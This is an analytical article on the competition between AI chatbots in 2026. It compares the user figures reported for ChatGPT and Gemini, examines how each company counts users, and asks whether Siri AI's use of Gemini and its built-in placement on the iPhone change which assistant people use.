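Meta's Muse had replaced ChatGPT at the top of the US chart of free iPhone apps by 18 September, four days after Apple released Siri AI, according to Hall (2026), in *Meta's new Muse AI agent app overtakes ChatGPT as top iPhone app*. The chart reflects new downloads, so it understates the popularity of an app like ChatGPT that many people already have. Still, many iPhone owners downloaded another assistant the same week a much better Siri became available. However, Meta could advertise Muse to Facebook and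 Instagram users, which a small company couldn't do.

### Did ChatGPT's growth slow?

OpenAI (2025) reported over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users at its developer conference in October 2025. A year later it reported 1.2 billion, up 50%. Over almost the same twelve months, Alphabet's count of monthly Gemini app users rose from 650 million to over a billion, up 54%. The companies round these figures, so the small difference in growth rates isn't meaningful.

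In 2026 OpenAI reported "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which may include people who used its other products but not ChatGPT. 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026) attributed the whole figure to ChatGPT, and gave over 35 million weekly users for ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's tools for office work and programming. Even if 35 million people used only those tools and were excluded from the count, ChatGPT would still have grown by about 46%.

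Growth slowed and then recovered during the year, which the yearly total does not show. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion* gives the earlier figures, and CTV News reported 900 million for late February 2026. A headline in The Information put ChatGPT close to a billion users on 28 July.

| Period | Weekly users | Average gain per month |
|---|---|---|
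| End of March to early October 2025 | 500 million to 800 million | About 50 million |
| Early October 2025 to late February 2026 | 800 million to 900 million | About 21 million |
| Late February to late July 2026 | 900 million to nearly 1 billion | Up to 20 million |
| Late July to late September 2026 | Nearly 1 billion to 1.2 billion | About 100 million |

ChatGPT's growth slowed sharply, but most of the first slow period came before Apple and Google announced their deal on 12 January. Growth then continued at nearly the same pace for the next five months. The Information reported in a headline that ChatGPT was nearing a billion weekly users seven months after OpenAI's target date. That puts the target date at about the end of 2025, so OpenAI had probably missed it before the announcement. CTV News, citing American media, linked the delay to stronger competition.

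The deal is unlikely to have slowed OpenAI's growth in the first half of 2026, because ChatGPT was still in Siri and the public didn't have the new Siri yet. Damage to OpenAI's reputation also seems an unlikely cause of a slowdown, since Claude gained a lot of ground in those months even though Apple had passed over Anthropic too. OpenAI might still have grown faster without the deal, and the available figures are too rounded to rule that out.

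The last row is hard to explain. Adding 200 million weekly users in two months would be about five times the pace of the spring. New products may have helped, as may students returning to their courses in September. Or OpenAI may have changed how it counts users. In August it wrote that "our models now reach more than one billion active users", without specifying weekly users or ChatGPT alone. If the definition changed, the true growth over the year was less than 50%.

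The Gemini app's growth slowed. It added roughly 200 million monthly users in the six months to July, reaching 950 million, then grew about 5% over the next three months to just over a billion in October.

### What the two counts leave out

ChatGPT's lead over Gemini is probably larger than the 20% implied by their user counts of 1.2 billion and a billion. OpenAI counts people who use its products at least once a week, while Google counts people who open the Gemini app at least once a month. An app with 100 people who use it every day and another 100 who each use it once a month has 200 monthly users, but only about 123 people open it in a typical week. A monthly count for ChatGPT would therefore be higher than 1.2 billion.

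Sensor Tower's comparable estimates for May 2026 were 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT and 662 million for Gemini, about 60% as many. Its Gemini estimate is well below Alphabet's own figures, which rose from over 750 million around the start of the year to 950 million by July. Sensor Tower estimates use from outside the company, while Alphabet can count its users directly but also decides what counts as use.

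Probably neither company's total includes Siri AI users. Siri AI sends their questions to OpenAI only if they ask for ChatGPT. Alphabet's figure is for the Gemini app, and 9to5Google (2025) thought the October 2025 number covered only the standalone app, not Gemini's appearances in other products. Google also couldn't easily count Siri's users if Apple's privacy protections work as described. Gemini's technology could therefore reach a hundred million iPhone owners through Siri without increasing Alphabet's figure of a billion.

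OpenAI may include people who use ChatGPT through Siri in its count of weekly users, since it once forecast how many weekly users the integration would add. It isn't clear how OpenAI counts those without an account.

Siri AI also had very little time to affect the 1.2 billion figure, which OpenAI published only 15 days after the release, before many people had installed the update. Even a real loss would be hard to see. If Siri AI eventually took 20 million weekly users from ChatGPT, a guess like the earlier one for January, OpenAI would replace them with new users in a month at its slow growth rate of early 2026, or in six days at its late-summer rate.

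### Chatbot use on iPhones before and after iOS 27

The best evidence would be each chatbot's share of use on iPhones alone, for the months before and after 14 September. No such figures had become public by early December 2026. The published data either stop before the release or mix iPhones with other devices.

The earlier data consistently show ChatGPT losing share. Comscore found that its share of US prompts fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore's data come from 500,000 to a million people who agreed to take part and may not be typical. Sensor Tower, which counts users rather than prompts, found that ChatGPT's share fell below 50% worldwide for the first time in March and reached 46.4% by the end of May. App data from Apptopia, reported by Fortune (2026) in February, showed Gemini rising from 14.7% to 25.2% in a year and Musk's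 Grok from 1.6% to 15.2%.

ChatGPT can lose share without losing users or prompts. If its share of prompts drops from 70% to 50%, its number of prompts stays level as long as the whole market grows by 40%. The market may have grown about that much. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026) projected that people worldwide would spend 36 billion hours on generative AI apps in the first half of 2026, up from 17.2 billion a year earlier. A market that doubles in a year grows by about 41% in six months. If American prompts grew at a similar rate, ChatGPT received about as many in June as in January, and its rivals got nearly all the growth.

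Sensor Tower's market-share figures also seem to count a person once for every assistant they use. The 1.1 billion users it reports for ChatGPT are 46.4% of about 2.4 billion, which looks like the sum of all the assistants' users. If so, someone who starts using Claude while still using ChatGPT lowers ChatGPT's share.

Apple's uneven release of Siri AI offers a good way to measure its effect on ChatGPT use. In the United States, an iPhone 16 can run Siri AI and a standard iPhone 15 can't. In France, neither phone has it. If Siri AI draws people away from ChatGPT, time spent in the ChatGPT app should have grown more slowly since September on American iPhone 16s than on the other phones. Comparing changes is better than comparing totals because people who buy newer phones may already have used AI more. If time in ChatGPT rose 10% on the older American phones and 4% on the newer ones, for example,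 Siri AI would be a plausible reason for the difference. Firms that track app use may already have the data.

### Is it enough to be built in?

Most people who see the Gemini deal as a turning point believe built-in placement decides which AI company wins. Bank of America analysts cited by Kahn and Nolan said the deal reinforced Gemini's position as a leading model for mobile devices. In *Apple's new Siri AI aims to dominate personal assistant market* (2026), EMARKETER said Apple's main strengths were the devices people already own and the personal data on them, which competitors can't match.

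Placement can matter a lot for quick questions, since few people will compare chatbots before asking when a shop closes. Google has long paid Apple large sums to be the default search engine in Safari for the same reason. A software update can also put a new Apple app on the Home Screen without the owner looking for it, as Miller (2026) described in *iOS 27 adds an all-new app to your iPhone’s Home Screen*.

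Apple may add to that advantage. Siegler (2026), in *Apple Leveraging Apps for AI • ChatGPT vs. Google Search*, thought that Apple's most consequential announcement of the autumn could be a preview that lets developers connect their apps fully to Siri, so that people can use an app without opening it. If enough developers do this, iPhone owners could start with Siri whenever they order groceries or book a taxi. OpenAI wants the same position for ChatGPT, and developers can now build whole apps inside it. But because Siri is already on the phone, OpenAI has to persuade people to start in ChatGPT instead.

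The opposing view is that device makers treat models as replaceable parts, while users seek out the chatbot they prefer. Apple's behaviour supports the first claim. It changed the model behind Siri but kept Siri's name, and its engineers seem to have built a way to change the model again. Miller (2026), in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*, reported that people can now choose to share data that improves Apple's own models, which could make Apple less dependent on Google over time.

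The reported price also suggests that supplying the model doesn't give Google a hold over iPhone users. At about $1 billion a year, Apple's fee would be $250 million a quarter. That is about 0.8% of the $30.71 billion Google's cloud business took in during the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). If Google gained such a hold, one would expect a much larger payment, either from Apple to Google or from Google to Apple.

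The evidence that users seek out chatbots is also fairly strong. Claude multiplied its share of American prompts without being built into any phone. A Pew Research Center survey, described in June in *ChatGPT is the most popular AI tool for people in the US* (Hutchinson, 2026), found ChatGPT ahead of products from companies with far more devices and apps. Users also spend more time on ChatGPT and Claude than on Gemini. Sensor Tower put the monthly time per user at about 215 minutes for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. Multiplying these times by the May user estimates gives ChatGPT about 3.6 times Gemini's total time, close to OpenAI's claim of four times the next largest AI app.

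The failure of ChatGPT in Siri is weak evidence for this view because ChatGPT had a poor place on the phone, so it wasn't a fair test of placement. It shows only that a poor place is worth little, which people who believe in the power of defaults would accept.

The two views are more compatible than they seem. Built-in placement could matter a great deal on the iPhone and still do little for Google, because Apple owns the placement. EMARKETER analyst Gadjo Sevilla expected the market to split, calling the new Siri "less of a takeover, but more like a fork in the road", with Apple offering safe, personal features and leaving the general-purpose chatbot to others. The minutes per user are consistent with that, since people who spend hours a month in ChatGPT are probably using it for more than quick questions.

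Android is the closest thing to a precedent. Google has put Gemini on phones worldwide, under the Gemini name and with the advantages of owning the operating system. That has very likely helped Gemini gain on ChatGPT, but in May 2026 it still had only about 60% as many monthly users, who on average spent less than half as long with it as ChatGPT's users spent with ChatGPT.
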